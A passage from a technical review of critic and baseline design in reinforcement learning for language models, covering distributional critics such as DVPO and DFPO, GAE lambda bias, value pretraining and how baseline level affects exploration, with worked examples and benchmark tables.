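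Index-by-index pairing can bias the value estimate even without reward noise. Suppose the next token leads to a state with success probability 0.2 in 70% of cases and to one with success probability 0.8 in the other 30%. The overall success probability is 0.38, so the true quantiles change from 0 to 1 at level 0.62. With λ = 0, DVPO's pairing trains each quantile on the same quantile of the next state. At every level between 0.2 and 0.8, that target is 0 in the weaker state and 1 in the stronger one. A critic trained with a plain quantile loss then predicts 0 up to level 0.7 and 1 above it, so its quantiles average 0.30 instead of 0.38. A λ close to 1 would presumably give a milder version of this bias.

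One hint that λ was below 1 comes from Zhu and colleagues' plot of the value distribution for a single token of an answer. DVPO's upper tail is wide in that plot, but calibration at λ = 1 should have narrowed it. This is weak evidence, because the plot covers only one token and the critic may not have converged.

### Majority votes and a learned reward model

DVPO's experiments used Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters. To create realistic noise in maths and science, Zhu and colleagues replaced the answer keys with majority votes over five answers. They kept maths problems on which at least three answers agreed (31,209 of 39,000) and science questions on which at least two agreed (10,075 of 26,529). Some science labels therefore differ from most of the model's answers to the same question.

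Narrowing only the lower tail is poorly suited to this kind of noise, because a wrong majority label produces false positives as well as false negatives, which puts errors among the high returns too. Every attempt at the question is also scored against the same wrong label. If the model gives the wrong majority answer 60% of the time, the return distribution is the same as for a problem it truly solves 60% of the time. No critic can distinguish these cases from the returns, however many quantiles it predicts.

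The dialogue experiment used a learned reward model instead. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on conversations in which an assistant answers phone calls for its user, and trained the reward model on 36,000 labelled examples. They then ran reinforcement learning on 50,952 conversations that excluded the transport, healthcare, entertainment and finance domains. GPT-4o used a fixed scoring guide to grade whether the assistant completed the task, dealt with the details of the request and conversed well.

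The table gives overall averages in per cent. The maths and science columns average the same seven benchmarks, four in maths and three in science. Reinforce++ and Dr.GRPO also have no critic.

| Method | Trained on science | Trained on maths | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.64 | 34.64 | 86.26 |
| GRPO | 35.77 | 35.28 | 28.75 |
| Dr.GRPO | 36.25 | 36.75 | 56.39 |
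| Reinforce++ | 37.72 | 36.65 | 83.85 |
| PPO | 37.34 | 34.72 | 85.20 |
| Worst-case PPO | 36.23 | 35.98 | no score |
| DVPO | 39.63 | 39.70 | 86.79 |

After science training, DVPO scored higher than PPO on all seven benchmarks. The largest difference was on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, where DVPO scored 56.67% and PPO 51.67%. Scores on this test differ by multiples of 1.67 points, which implies two attempts per problem, so DVPO had three more correct answers out of 60. The 3.6-point lead on MATH-500 is more reliable because it corresponds to 18 problems.

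The in-domain science results are odd. Training on science raised the science average only from 2.96% to 3.83%, but raised the maths average from 58.40% to 66.48%. GPQA, one of the three science tests, gives four options per question, so random guessing should score about 25%, yet the model scored 3.10% before training and 4.71% after DVPO. The evaluation may have withheld the options or rejected most answers for their format. In either case, scores this low are weak evidence of how well the model learned science with DVPO.

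Some of the improvement in maths might also have come from learning to finish an answer. Zhu and colleagues limited each round of generation to 4,096 tokens and graded the result of the last round, so a model that reached its answer sooner could score higher without reasoning better. They don't report how answer length differed between the methods.

Worst-case PPO, which Zhu and colleagues also call robust Bellman PPO, tests plain pessimism. Its critic has several heads that each predict a single value, and it uses the lowest prediction both as the current estimate and to compute the training target. It scored 1.1 points below PPO after science training but 1.3 points above it after maths training, so the averages do not show that pessimism hurts in general. The stronger evidence against pessimism comes from dialogue, where worst-case PPO often wrote long, incoherent replies to unfamiliar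 tasks and broke the required format, which made grading impossible.

For dialogue, DVPO's main benefit was avoiding the losses seen with other methods. It raised the overall score by 0.53 points, while every other reinforcement learning method lowered it, GRPO drastically. Its score rose from 84.50% to 87.73% in transport but fell from 90.23% to 87.67% in healthcare. Zhu and colleagues stopped training early for this comparison because some methods got worse with further training.

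### Which terms helped

Zhu and colleagues also added the loss terms in stages, training on science each time. The overall average was 34.64% before reinforcement learning and rose as follows.

| Loss | Overall average (%) | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression | 36.63 | +1.99 |
| With head agreement | 38.02 | +1.39 |
| With tail calibration | 38.42 | +0.40 |
| With the mean-shift penalty | 38.65 | +0.23 |
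| Full loss | 39.63 | +0.98 |

About two thirds of the total gain over the untrained model came before any tail terms were added. Compared with ordinary PPO, however, the tail and mean-shift terms account for most of DVPO's lead. PPO, with its single-value critic, reached 37.34% and did better than quantile regression alone. Adding head agreement to quantile regression put it 0.68 points ahead of PPO, and the tail and mean-shift terms added another 1.61.

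Adding head agreement and tail calibration to quantile regression raised out-of-domain accuracy from 61.37% to 64.42%. The paper credits tail calibration with the full gain, but part of it came from head agreement. The overall averages imply that out-of-domain accuracy was already close to 64% before tail calibration.

The largest gain after head agreement came when Zhu and colleagues added the tail-variance and curvature terms last. Neither term has a net direct effect on the mean, so if the gain is real, it must have come through the shared network or interactions with the other terms. The two terms would then be useful as regularisers, but the gain would not show that a wider upper tail led the policy to explore more.

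The mean-shift penalty raised out-of-domain accuracy from 64.42% to 65.17% and lowered in-domain accuracy from 3.74% to 3.29%. These changes are tiny, though they follow the pattern one might hope for from a term meant to help generalisation. Two more correct attempts on AIME24 would raise the out-of-domain average by 0.83 points, more than the penalty did. A single attempt changes the overall average by 0.24 points, about as much as the penalty raised it.

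Zhu and colleagues report no repeated training runs for DVPO, so small effects in the ablation could be due to chance. With 60 attempts, randomness in generating the answers can also shift an AIME24 score by about six points in a typical run, which changes the overall average by about 0.9 points.

They also varied the tail size and the number of quantiles. In both cases, the setting they chose performed best on the same benchmarks used for the main result.

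| Share of quantiles in each tail | Overall average (%) | Number of quantiles | Overall average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.44 | 50 | 37.02 |
| 0.05 | 36.97 | 100 | 38.38 |
| 0.1 | 39.63 | 200 | 39.63 |
| 0.2 | 37.41 | 500 | 37.64 |

Much of the peak at 0.1 comes from two short sets of competition problems, AIME24 and AMC23, which account for 2.5 of the 2.7 points between 0.1 and 0.05. AIME24 alone accounts for 1.4 of the 2.0 points between 200 quantiles and 500. Changing the number of quantiles may also have changed the balance of the loss. If the code follows the printed equations, going from 50 quantiles to 500 makes the tail-calibration terms ten times as strong, so the experiment would not isolate the benefit of finer detail.

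The result for a tail size of 0 is hard to reconcile with the ablation. With no quantiles in the tails, the tail terms should disappear, leaving quantile regression, head agreement, risk weighting and the mean-shift penalty. This version scored 36.44%, whereas quantile regression and head agreement alone scored 38.02%. Either risk weighting and the mean-shift penalty lower the score without the tail terms, or similar runs can differ by about 1.6 points, which is the same size as the gain attributed to all the later terms together.

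### DFPO and the return to symmetry

Zhu, Xi and colleagues (February 2026) drop the mean-shift penalty in *DFPO*, a follow-up method. They object that DVPO-style critics learn each quantile as a separate number. DFPO's critic instead uses flow matching, learning to turn random noise into samples from the return distribution. It starts with a number z₀ drawn from a standard normal distribution and moves it along a path whose end point is a possible return. In training, the critic draws a noise value x₀ and a target return x₁, picks a random point on the straight line between them, and learns to predict the velocity, x₁ − x₀, by squared error. Fifty end points, sorted by size, serve as quantiles.

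Zhu and colleagues argue that one step along the path is enough when the critic is in use. At the start of the path, the noise value carries no information about the target return. The prediction with the lowest squared error there is E[x₁] − z₀, so a single full step ends at

z₀ + (E[x₁] − z₀) = E[x₁],

the mean return, whatever the initial noise. With the flow loss alone, a one-step critic would therefore predict a single value, like an ordinary critic. The paper describes the step in similar terms, as an approximation to a global expectation that filters out noise. In its experiments, one sampling step during training gave the highest average, 40.25%, compared with 38.26% for five steps, 38.37% for ten and 39.53% for twenty.

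DFPO's loss adds a pull towards the critic's current mean (weight 0.1), a term that keeps the paths straight (0.01), and terms for tail calibration (0.5) and curvature (0.5). It also gives between 1 and 1.5 times the normal weight to states where the output is sensitive to the initial noise. These terms all treat low and high returns symmetrically, except that the tails differ in length by one quantile. Zhu and colleagues still describe the aim as suppressing the lower tail and expanding the upper one, but the loss no longer contains the features that made DVPO asymmetric.

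DFPO scored about as well as DVPO had in the earlier paper. It averaged 40.25% after science training, 0.62 points higher than DVPO, and 39.34% after maths training, 0.36 points lower. The DFPO experiments did not include DVPO as a baseline. With Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model, DFPO scored 33.75% after science training, compared with 32.45% for PPO, 31.72% for worst-case PPO and 30.78% before training.

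The ablation again attributes little to the tails.

| DFPO loss | Overall average (%) |
|---|---|
| Distributional loss | 36.63 |
| With flow matching | 38.32 |
| With tail calibration | 38.35 |
| With curvature | 38.82 |
| With sensitivity weighting | 38.94 |
| With the anchor and straight-path terms | 39.90 |
| With a limit on how abruptly the flow can change | 40.25 |

Tail calibration and curvature together added 0.50 points. The tails had a larger effect in the risk-interval experiment, where setting them to zero in the finished method lowered its score from 40.25% to 37.68%, and widening them to 0.2 lowered it to 37.21%. As in DVPO, 0.1 was the best of the four sizes. The tail terms may matter more once the other terms are in place, though both experiments used the same small benchmarks.

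This time Zhu and colleagues repeated the main experiment with four random seeds, which gave 39.74%, 39.75%, 40.09% and 40.25%. The headline result is the highest of these. The 0.51-point range suggests that luck in training does not explain DFPO's 2.9-point lead over PPO, although PPO has only one run. It also makes DVPO's 2.3-point lead easier to believe. However, the mean-shift penalty's effect of 0.23 points is smaller than the range across DFPO's seeds.

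Differences in baseline scores between the two papers suggest that the results may be noisier than they first appear. After maths training, Reinforce++ scored 36.65% in the DVPO paper and 38.10% in the DFPO paper, while Dr.GRPO scored 36.75% and 38.23%. If the later figures reflect better runs of the same methods, DVPO's lead over its best maths-trained competitor shrinks from 2.95 points to 1.47. Worst-case PPO has identical scores in both papers, but they describe it differently. In the DFPO paper, it takes the minimum of 200 distributional predictions, which would be far more pessimistic than a minimum over a few heads. On the problem with success probability 0.3, the lowest of 200 accurate quantiles is 0.

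In the longer dialogue runs, noisy rewards quickly damaged the policy trained with PPO. After 1,000 steps it scored 61.55%, while DFPO scored 87.31%, about a point above the starting model. But PPO had peaked at 88.8% earlier in training, above DFPO's final score, so stopping it near that peak might have worked as well as the new critic, provided that someone could identify the right moment without using the test results. GPT-4o's grades also deserve some caution. Its average differed from that of four human annotators by only 0.02 on a five-point scale, but they could still have disagreed about individual conversations.

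### Distributional critics from other groups

DVPO and DFPO come from the same group, which also treats the critic as a filter for reward noise in *VRPO* (Zhu, 2026). Two other groups have tried distributional critics for language models, and one of them lets the tails affect the policy directly. *Beyond Scalar Critics*, by Liu, Chen and colleagues, proposes DistRLVR, whose critic predicts both quantiles and a categorical distribution, which assigns a probability to each of a set of fixed return levels. When computing the advantage, its "tail-aware advantage shaping" amplifies tails that it identifies as informative. The policy update no longer depends on the mean alone, so the argument about averaging does not apply.

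Suppose a good step raises the success probability on a very hard problem from 0.02 to 0.08. The mean return rises by 0.06, while the average of the top tenth of returns rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so an advantage based on that tail would be ten times as large. This could help a model learn from rare successes. But it would also amplify checker errors by the same factor, since a 2% false-positive rate on an impossible problem also puts the top-tenth average at 0.2. On all but the hardest problems, the top tenth of returns is already all ones and would give no signal.

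Liu and colleagues report a 24.1% overall improvement over PPO on mathematical reasoning, along with faster learning and a better chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. Unlike DVPO, which addresses wrong labels, their work focuses on rewards that arrive only at the end and are almost always 0 or 1, so the gain is not evidence of robustness to reward noise.

*DisPPO*, presented at ICML 2026, also replaces PPO's single value with quantiles, on the grounds that one partial answer can lead to very different outcomes, which a single value can't represent. The method improved on strong baselines in maths, database queries, tool use and training on human preferences, with little extra training overhead. These results support the idea that a distributional critic can help a language model even without DVPO's penalties.

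*EasyPPO* (Gonzalez, 2026) makes the critic less sensitive to noise by reducing the weight of prompts whose returns vary widely, while still predicting a single value rather than a distribution. It also outperforms PPO.

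## How a biased value estimate changes the policy update

Critic losses such as DVPO's affect the policy mainly by raising or lowering the critic's mean prediction. The size of this effect depends on the GAE parameter λ. When λ is below 1, an error in the critic can push the policy in a wrong direction, and more data does not correct this. For example, the policy may learn to write shorter answers even though length has no effect on the reward.

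### Which errors cancel

Suppose the critic predicts the true value of each state plus an error b(s), which is positive when the critic is too optimistic. Each one-step prediction error δₜ then contains an extra γb(sₜ₊₁) − b(sₜ). In the GAE sum, each state's error partly cancels between one step and the next. The expected advantage is

E[Âₜ] = A(sₜ, aₜ) − b(sₜ) + γ(1 − λ) E[ Σₗ (γλ)ˡ b(sₜ₊ₗ₊₁) ],

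where A is the true advantage and the sum starts at l = 0.

The term −b(sₜ) is the same for every action, so it cancels from the average update, as any baseline does. The probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so pushing every action up or down by the same amount, weighted by its probability, does not change them. The action influences which states follow, so the sum over later states affects the average update unless λ = 1 or the errors happen to be equal after every action.

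Suppose tokens A and B lead to equally good continuations of 50 more states, but the critic's predictions are 0.1 too high after A and 0.1 too low after B. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, the critic's error adds 0.1 × (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) = 0.092 to A's advantage and subtracts the same amount from B's. The policy learns to prefer A even though B is equally good. At λ = 0.95, 92% of the critic's error enters the advantage estimate, compared with 5% at λ = 0.999.

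Critic errors can also hide real differences in value. If a critic predicts the same value c at every position, all the one-step errors are zero except the last, which is R − c. A token with n states left then gets an advantage of λⁿ(R − c). At λ = 0.95, a decisive mistake 200 tokens before the end receives about 0.004% of R − c. Real critics vary somewhat across positions, but the PPO critics that Li and colleagues examined were flat enough within many solutions for this to be a concern.

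So when λ is below 1, a critic needs to rank continuations correctly. Shan and colleagues tested how well critics do this by having them pick the best of several candidate next segments. An ordinary critic chose correctly 60.4% of the time with two candidates and 20.4% with eight, where guessing would give 50% and 12.5%. Their own critic, which reasons in text before giving a number, reached 71.1% and 33.2%. The policy trained with the reasoning critic averaged 51.9% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 50.4% for the ordinary critic and 50.2% for GRPO.

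### Uniform errors and answer length

An error that is the same in every unfinished state can still bias the update, because the value after the end of an episode is known to be zero. Let the error be a constant b, with γ = 1 and n states still to come before the end. The weights in the sum add up to 1 − λⁿ, so the net error in the advantage is

−b + b(1 − λⁿ) = −bλⁿ.

With b = 0.2 and λ = 0.95, the error is −0.2 if the model stops now (n = 0), but only about −0.015 if it writes 50 more states. The bias therefore favours continuing over stopping by about 0.185. This happens because an optimistic critic overrates every unfinished answer, and stopping replaces the overrated prediction with the actual reward. A uniformly pessimistic critic favours stopping.

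The table gives the error in the advantage for b = 0.2. Only differences within a column affect the average update.

| States still to come | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.200 | −0.200 | −0.200 |
| 10 | −0.120 | −0.181 | −0.200 |
| 50 | −0.015 | −0.121 | −0.200 |
| 500 | 0.000 | −0.001 | −0.200 |

A loss that raises predictions across the board, as the mean-shift penalty can, would thus also favour longer answers when λ is below 1.

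### Why PPO's answers shrank

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition maths with two common settings: λ = 0.95 and a critic that started as a copy of a reward model. Soon after training began, responses became much shorter and accuracy fell. The reward depended only on the final answer, so it was unlikely to favour shorter responses.

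Yuan and colleagues attribute the collapse to initializing the critic from a reward model. A reward model learns to score complete answers, and theirs gave lower scores the earlier a text broke off. The critic therefore began by underestimating the value of unfinished answers, especially near the beginning.

Uneven pessimism is worse than uniform pessimism. Suppose the critic undervalues unfinished reasoning by 0.4 and text within the final answer by only 0.1. At λ = 0.95, the sum over later states contributes about −0.40 to the advantage of a token that continues the reasoning for 200 more tokens, but only about −0.06 to that of a token that begins a 20-token final answer. This bias raises the advantage of starting the answer by about 0.34 relative to continuing the reasoning.

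Yuan and colleagues explain the collapse slightly differently. They point out that early tokens had the most inflated advantages, which led the model to favour them. But inflation shared by every token possible at a given position cancels on average. The answers get shorter because inflation differs between tokens that move towards an ending and tokens that continue the reasoning.

Their method, VC-PPO, adds two fixes. Value pretraining trains the critic on the observed returns of answers sampled from a frozen policy, before the policy starts to learn. Decoupled GAE then uses λ = 1 for the critic's training targets while keeping a lower λ for the policy's advantages. *VAPO*, a follow-up by Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), calculates that with λ = 0.95 in the targets, only 0.6% of the final reward reaches a token 100 positions earlier. The critic would then learn its early predictions almost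 entirely from its later ones, and the reward model's initial errors could persist.

Such errors can be hard to notice. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) tracked the share of variation in a critic's targets that its predictions explained. With λ = 0.99 in the targets, this share quickly approached 100% while policy training remained unstable. The targets contained the critic's own earlier predictions, so the critic could easily match them without predicting the reward.

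With a context of 8,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 41.9 on AIME problems, a very large improvement over PPO's 5.6, while GRPO scored 35.8. The headline result of VC-PPO, a rise from 5.6 to 49.0, compares PPO at 8,000 tokens with VC-PPO at 16,000.

It is less clear how much each repair contributed. Without decoupled GAE, VC-PPO's score fell to 29.4. This run has the same AIME and GPQA scores as one with λ = 1 for both the critic and the policy, so they are probably the same run. In that case, the drop measures the benefit of a lower λ for the policy, not the effect of bootstrapped critic targets. The *VAPO* experiments support both repairs more directly. The full method scored 60 on AIME24, compared with 33 without decoupling and 11 without value pretraining.

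Pretraining also depends on suitable data. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *S3AC* that few answers sampled from the initial policy are both long and correct. A critic trained on these samples could learn that long answers fail, which would again favour short ones when λ is below 1. They instead pooled answers from policies of different strengths, and both the critic's early predictions and the policy's progress improved. On a model with 397 billion parameters, their full method averaged 87.3% on five benchmarks, against 85.1% for a modern version of GRPO.

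### Does any value function leave the update unbiased?

Yuan and colleagues argue that decoupling is safe because plugging an arbitrary value function into GAE adds no bias to the policy gradient. Their derivation writes the advantage as a weighted average of multi-step returns minus V(sₜ), and then drops V(sₜ) because it cancels. That step is correct. But every return that stops before the end of the answer has the form

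rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₕ₋₁ + V(sₜ₊ₕ),

and so contains the critic's own estimate of a later state. The action helps determine that state, so an error there does not cancel. The example with tokens A and B is a counterexample to the claim.

Schulman and colleagues had already drawn this distinction when they introduced GAE. A weaker version of the claim, that the policy and the critic can use different values of λ, holds because the bias depends on the critic's errors and not on which λ produced them. The stronger version is hard to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues' own PPO run, where a badly initialised critic ruined the policy.

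### Trading bias for noise

Setting λ = 1 removes the bias, but slightly lower values performed better in two studies. When Yuan and colleagues varied the policy's λ, with the critic's targets fixed at λ = 1, AIME scores were 34.3 at 0.9, 41.3 at 0.95, 41.9 at 0.99 and 29.4 at 1. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, compared λ = 1 with 0.999888, which passes about 40% of the final reward signal to the first token of an 8,192-token answer. They found significantly higher rewards at the lower setting, though they ran each setting only twice. They suggest that many earlier comparisons missed this range because they tried only much lower values.

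Other results favour λ = 1. It worked best in *Start Classifying*, and Qi and colleagues found that lowering λ to 0.99 destabilised a previously stable run. Training at 0.99 became much more stable once they trained the critic on observed returns and limited its predictions to the range of possible rewards. The best λ seems to depend on how good the critic is.

It also depends on the amount of data in each update. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, measure how closely an update points in the direction of the true policy gradient, using the cosine of the angle between them. For a batch of B solutions, they approximate its expected value as

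c / √(1 + ν/B),

where c is the cosine for an infinitely large batch and ν measures the noise. Bias lowers c. A larger batch shrinks ν/B but cannot raise the result above c.

Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 100 solutions per update, PPO's cosine is 0.57 and GRPO's is 0.30. The cosines are equal at 1,500 solutions, and at 10,000 PPO's is 0.80 and GRPO's is 0.95. PPO, the biased method, is therefore better as long as noise is the main problem.

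Wei and colleagues found this pattern when they trained a three-billion-parameter model on maths. They used a rule from *VAPO* that adjusts λ to the length L of each answer,

λ = 1 − 1/(αL),

so that the share of the final reward signal reaching the first token is about e^(−1/α) at any length. With α = 0.1, that share is only 0.005%, and GRPO overtook PPO at batches of about 1,000 solutions. With α = 1.5, the share is 51%, and GRPO drew level from 256 solutions but did not pull ahead even at 4,096. The formula fits their simple control tasks better than language models, whose training uses slightly outdated samples and an optimiser that rescales updates.

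### A critic that overrates failures

*Start Classifying* reports large gains from changing how the critic learns, even with λ = 1. Its method, HL-Gauss PPO, replaces the critic's single output with probabilities for 101 return levels. It trains the critic with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, to match a narrow bell curve around the observed return. PPO then uses only the mean of the predicted distribution.

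The researchers sampled 64 attempts at each AIME problem and excluded problems that the model always or never solved. On AIME24, the squared-error critic produced an average advantage of −0.597 for failures and +0.227 for successes. Its average prediction was therefore about 0.60 on failures and 0.77 on successes. The categorical critic's average advantages were −0.466 for failures and +0.458 for successes.

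An accurate critic's advantages average zero, so if a share p of attempts succeed, the ratio of the average penalty to the average reward should be p/(1 − p). Equal magnitudes are therefore consistent with an accurate critic only if half of attempts succeed. The squared-error critic's ratio of 2.63 would be correct at a success rate of 72%, and the categorical critic's 1.02 at about 50%. Benchmark results suggest that the true rate was closer to 50%, so the squared-error critic was probably too optimistic overall. The PPO model succeeded on 34.3% of AIME24 attempts and solved 63% of the problems at least once, which implies a success rate of about 54% on the problems it could solve at all.

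Sampling 256 continuations of each partial solution gives more direct evidence. The squared-error critic overrated partial solutions that were likely to fail and underrated those likely to succeed, the same pattern as in critics that cannot tell states apart. The gap was widest where the true success probability was between 0 and 0.5. In that range, the Brier score, a squared-error measure for predicted probabilities, was 0.296 for the squared-error critic and 0.121 for the categorical one.

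The imbalance changed during training, so it is not a fixed property of squared error. At step 30, the ratio was 0.134, meaning successes had much larger advantages than failures. It passed 1 between steps 90 and 150 and reached 2.63 at step 300. The ratio should rise somewhat as a model improves, because p rises.

Across five sets of competition problems, the categorical critic raised average accuracy from 15.88% to 18.74%. It also raised pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, from 38.48% with ordinary PPO to 48.06%. The model had scored 40.74% before reinforcement learning, so ordinary PPO had slightly narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. Small changes on hard problems have a large effect on pass@256. If the chance of solving a problem in one attempt rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, the chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts rises from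 23% to 54%.

A simpler critic that predicted success or failure by binary classification reached 45.67% on pass@256, three quarters of the gain, but its average accuracy was 15.50%, slightly below ordinary PPO's. The smoothed targets therefore seem to matter for average accuracy.

### Why an error that cancels can still matter

Cancellation is a statement about the average over infinitely many samples, and a training run sees only some of them. When λ = 1 and the reward is 0 or 1, the average squared advantage in a state with success probability p is

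E[(R − V)²] = p(1 − p) + b².

For a hard problem with success probability p = 0.05, the mean squared advantage is 0.0475 with a perfect critic and 0.17 with a critic that predicts 0.4. If the size of the gradient is unrelated to the outcome, the policy update has about 3.6 times the variance with the biased critic, and averaging it down to the same noise level takes about 3.6 times as many attempts.

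Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, but the value estimate is 0.4. In a batch of eight attempts, there is a 66% chance that all of them fail. Every token in those attempts then receives an advantage of −0.4 instead of −0.05, which shifts more probability to tokens the model did not sample. When an attempt succeeds, its tokens receive +0.6 instead of +0.95. Over many batches, the heavier penalties on failures make up for the weaker reinforcement of successes. But the policy changes after every batch, so if early penalties happen to make the successful approach rarer, later batches may not contain it at all.

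Venkatraman and colleagues found evidence that this kind of noise affects results. They gave the critic information hidden from the policy, such as the correct answer or other attempts at the same problem. Because they used λ = 1, the extra information could help the policy only by making the updates less noisy. The better-informed critic led to higher rewards than an ordinary critic in all four comparisons. The gain was largest in Sudoku, where the critic could see the completed grid.

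PPO's clipping can also prevent an offset from cancelling, because it removes the updates for tokens whose probability has already reached its limit. If failures carry much larger advantages than successes, their tokens may reach the limit first. Qi and colleagues point out that the limit is also uneven because it applies to the ratio of new to old probability. With the usual 20% limit, a token with probability 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012 before clipping, while one with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6. In their test with λ = 1, training with PPO collapsed, while a version that limits the absolute change in probability remained stable. They did not vary the critic's error, so the test shows only that clipping can destabilize training even at λ = 1.

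Many PPO implementations subtract the batch average from all advantages and divide by their standard deviation, which counts against the explanation based on unequal advantages. *Start Classifying* argues that this does not remove the imbalance, but subtracting the average does change the ratio between negative and positive advantages. If successes and failures are equally common, the average of −0.597 and +0.227 is −0.185, and subtracting it leaves −0.412 and +0.412. With this step, the overall imbalance would not affect the policy update, although errors that differ between problems or partial solutions would. The categorical critic may therefore do better because it tells states apart more accurately. The researchers caution that their measurements do not prove that balanced advantages are the only cause of the better results.

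## How the level of the baseline affects exploration

An error in the baseline doesn't change the average update, but it does change individual updates. When a policy learns from its own fresh samples, a low baseline makes it settle early on whatever it happened to try, while a high one keeps it trying alternatives. Training on old samples can reverse these effects, and in experiments that trained language models this way, a baseline slightly below the average reward worked best.

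### Two kinds of optimism

An optimistic estimate of an untried action makes the policy more likely to choose that action, which is how optimistic actor-critic and exploration bonuses work. A baseline, by contrast, is a single number for the whole state. If it is too high, the sampled action's return falls below it, and the update lowers that action's probability.

Suppose a policy chooses between actions A and B with a softmax, which turns each action's score, called its logit, into a probability. Both logits start at 0, so both probabilities are 0.5. The agent samples A and earns 0.5, but learns nothing about B. With a step size of 1 and a baseline b, A's logit changes by (0.5 − b) × 0.5 and B's by the opposite amount. At b = 0, A's logit rises by 0.25 and its probability rises to 0.62. At b = 0.75, A's logit falls by 0.125 and its probability falls to 0.44.

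The next table also shows what happens if the agent samples B. Each entry is the change in A's logit minus the change in B's, so a positive entry means the update favours A.

| Reward for B | Baseline | Agent samples A | Agent samples B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.50 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 0 | 0.75 | −0.25 | +0.75 | +0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | +0.50 | −1.00 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

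The averages are the same for both baselines, but the mistakes have different consequences. If B is better and the baseline is 0, sampling A first makes A more likely, so the agent is less likely to try B and discover its mistake. If B is worthless and the baseline is 0.75, sampling A first wrongly makes B more likely, but the agent then tries B and the next update corrects the error.

With more than two actions, a high baseline is an imprecise way to explore. When the sampled action loses probability, the softmax update raises each other action's logit in proportion to its own current probability. Actions that were already likely therefore benefit most, whereas an exploration bonus favours actions with little data.

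### Committing early

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas et al., 2020) separates the baseline's effect on exploration from the effect of noise. The variance of the update is a quadratic function of the baseline with its minimum at some b*, so b* + ε and b* − ε give equally noisy updates. The experiments use natural policy gradient, which for a softmax policy divides each step by the sampled action's probability, so rare actions get large updates.

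In Chung and colleagues' main example, three actions paid 1, 0.7 and 0. The policy began with a probability of about 88% on the worst action and less than 1% on the best. With ε = −0.5, the policy quickly became almost deterministic, and some of the 15 runs ended on the action worth 0.7. With ε = +0.5, all 15 runs reached the best action, though progress could be slower. The researchers call the first behaviour committal and the second non-committal.

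Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline also ended on the second-best action, which has a reward of 0.7. That baseline can fall below 0.7, and sampling the second-best action then makes that action more likely. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 avoids this because only the best action has a reward above it. Chung and colleagues prove that such a baseline always leads to the best action in this problem, even though its updates have higher variance. But choosing such a baseline requires knowing the rewards.

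Using the policy's true value as the baseline also led every run to the best action. Chung and colleagues call this baseline optimistic because it typically lies above b* as training proceeds. But the true value is the expected return, so their result partly shows the risk of using a lower baseline.

A very low baseline can make learning settle on a poor action. With two actions worth 1 and 0, a baseline of −1 reinforces every sampled action, including the worthless one. In 100 runs at each of three step sizes, the share that settled on the worthless action rose with step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%.

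Chung and colleagues found a similar pattern in a maze of four rooms, where the nearer goals gave rewards of 0.3 and 0.6 and the furthest gave 1. With ε = −1, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal. Higher baselines led to more reward and kept the policy more varied, but the policy never fully settled on the best route.

### The committal rate

Mei and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, make the idea of commitment precise. They imagine that the agent samples the same action a at every step and ask how quickly the probability of doing anything else disappears. If πₜ(a) is the action's probability after t steps, the committal rate is

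κ = sup{ α ≥ 0 : lim sup tᵅ(1 − πₜ(a)) < ∞ }.

So κ is 1 if the remaining probability shrinks like 1/t, 2 if it shrinks like 1/t², and infinite if it shrinks exponentially.

The chance that an agent repeats action a forever is the product of πₜ(a) over all steps t. If the total probability of the other actions shrinks as 1/tᶜ, this chance is above zero only when the rate c is greater than 1. For example, if that probability is 1/(t + 1)² at each step from t = 1, the product is 1/2, so an agent that starts on a bad action has an even chance of never trying another. If it is 1/(t + 1), the product is 0, so the agent is certain to try another action eventually.

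With positive rewards and no baseline, natural policy gradient has an infinite committal rate, because each time an action is sampled, its logit grows by at least a fixed amount. Subtracting the policy's true value lowers the rate to 1. As the policy concentrates on one action, the policy's value approaches that action's reward, so the advantage shrinks and the logit grows more slowly. Mei and colleagues prove that the policy then reaches the best action with probability 1. The variance of the updates is unbounded with or without this baseline, so reduced variance cannot explain why the baseline helps.

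Learning can still be slow despite the guarantee. In a simulation with 20 actions and noisy rewards, the policy started with 88% probability on an action worth 0.95 and took about eight million updates to move to the best action, worth 0.97.

The proof assumes a perfect critic, but its reasoning probably extends to a biased one. If the baseline is always 0.1 below the true value, a repeated action keeps an advantage of about 0.1 however certain the policy becomes, so its logit grows steadily and the committal rate is again infinite. If the baseline is always 0.1 above the true value, the dominant action keeps losing probability and the policy never fully settles.

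The risk of settling on a worse action is greater with natural policy gradient than with the methods that train language models. Ordinary policy gradient takes smaller steps as a policy becomes deterministic, and Chung and colleagues prove that it converges to the better of two actions. In their runs with a negative baseline, though, it could stay near the worse action for a long time.

### Successes and failures under a shifted baseline

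Language-model researchers often set the baseline by shifting the group's average reward. Let p be the share of accepted solutions and p + δ the baseline, so a positive δ is optimistic and a negative δ is conservative. (Some papers write p − δ, which reverses the sign.) Before any division by the standard deviation, an accepted solution gets an advantage of 1 − p − δ and a rejected one gets −(p + δ). The table lists both advantages, with the accepted solution's first.

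| Success rate p | δ = −0.1 | δ = 0 | δ = +0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +1.05 / +0.05 | +0.95 / −0.05 | +0.85 / −0.15 |
| 0.50 | +0.60 / −0.40 | +0.50 / −0.50 | +0.40 / −0.60 |
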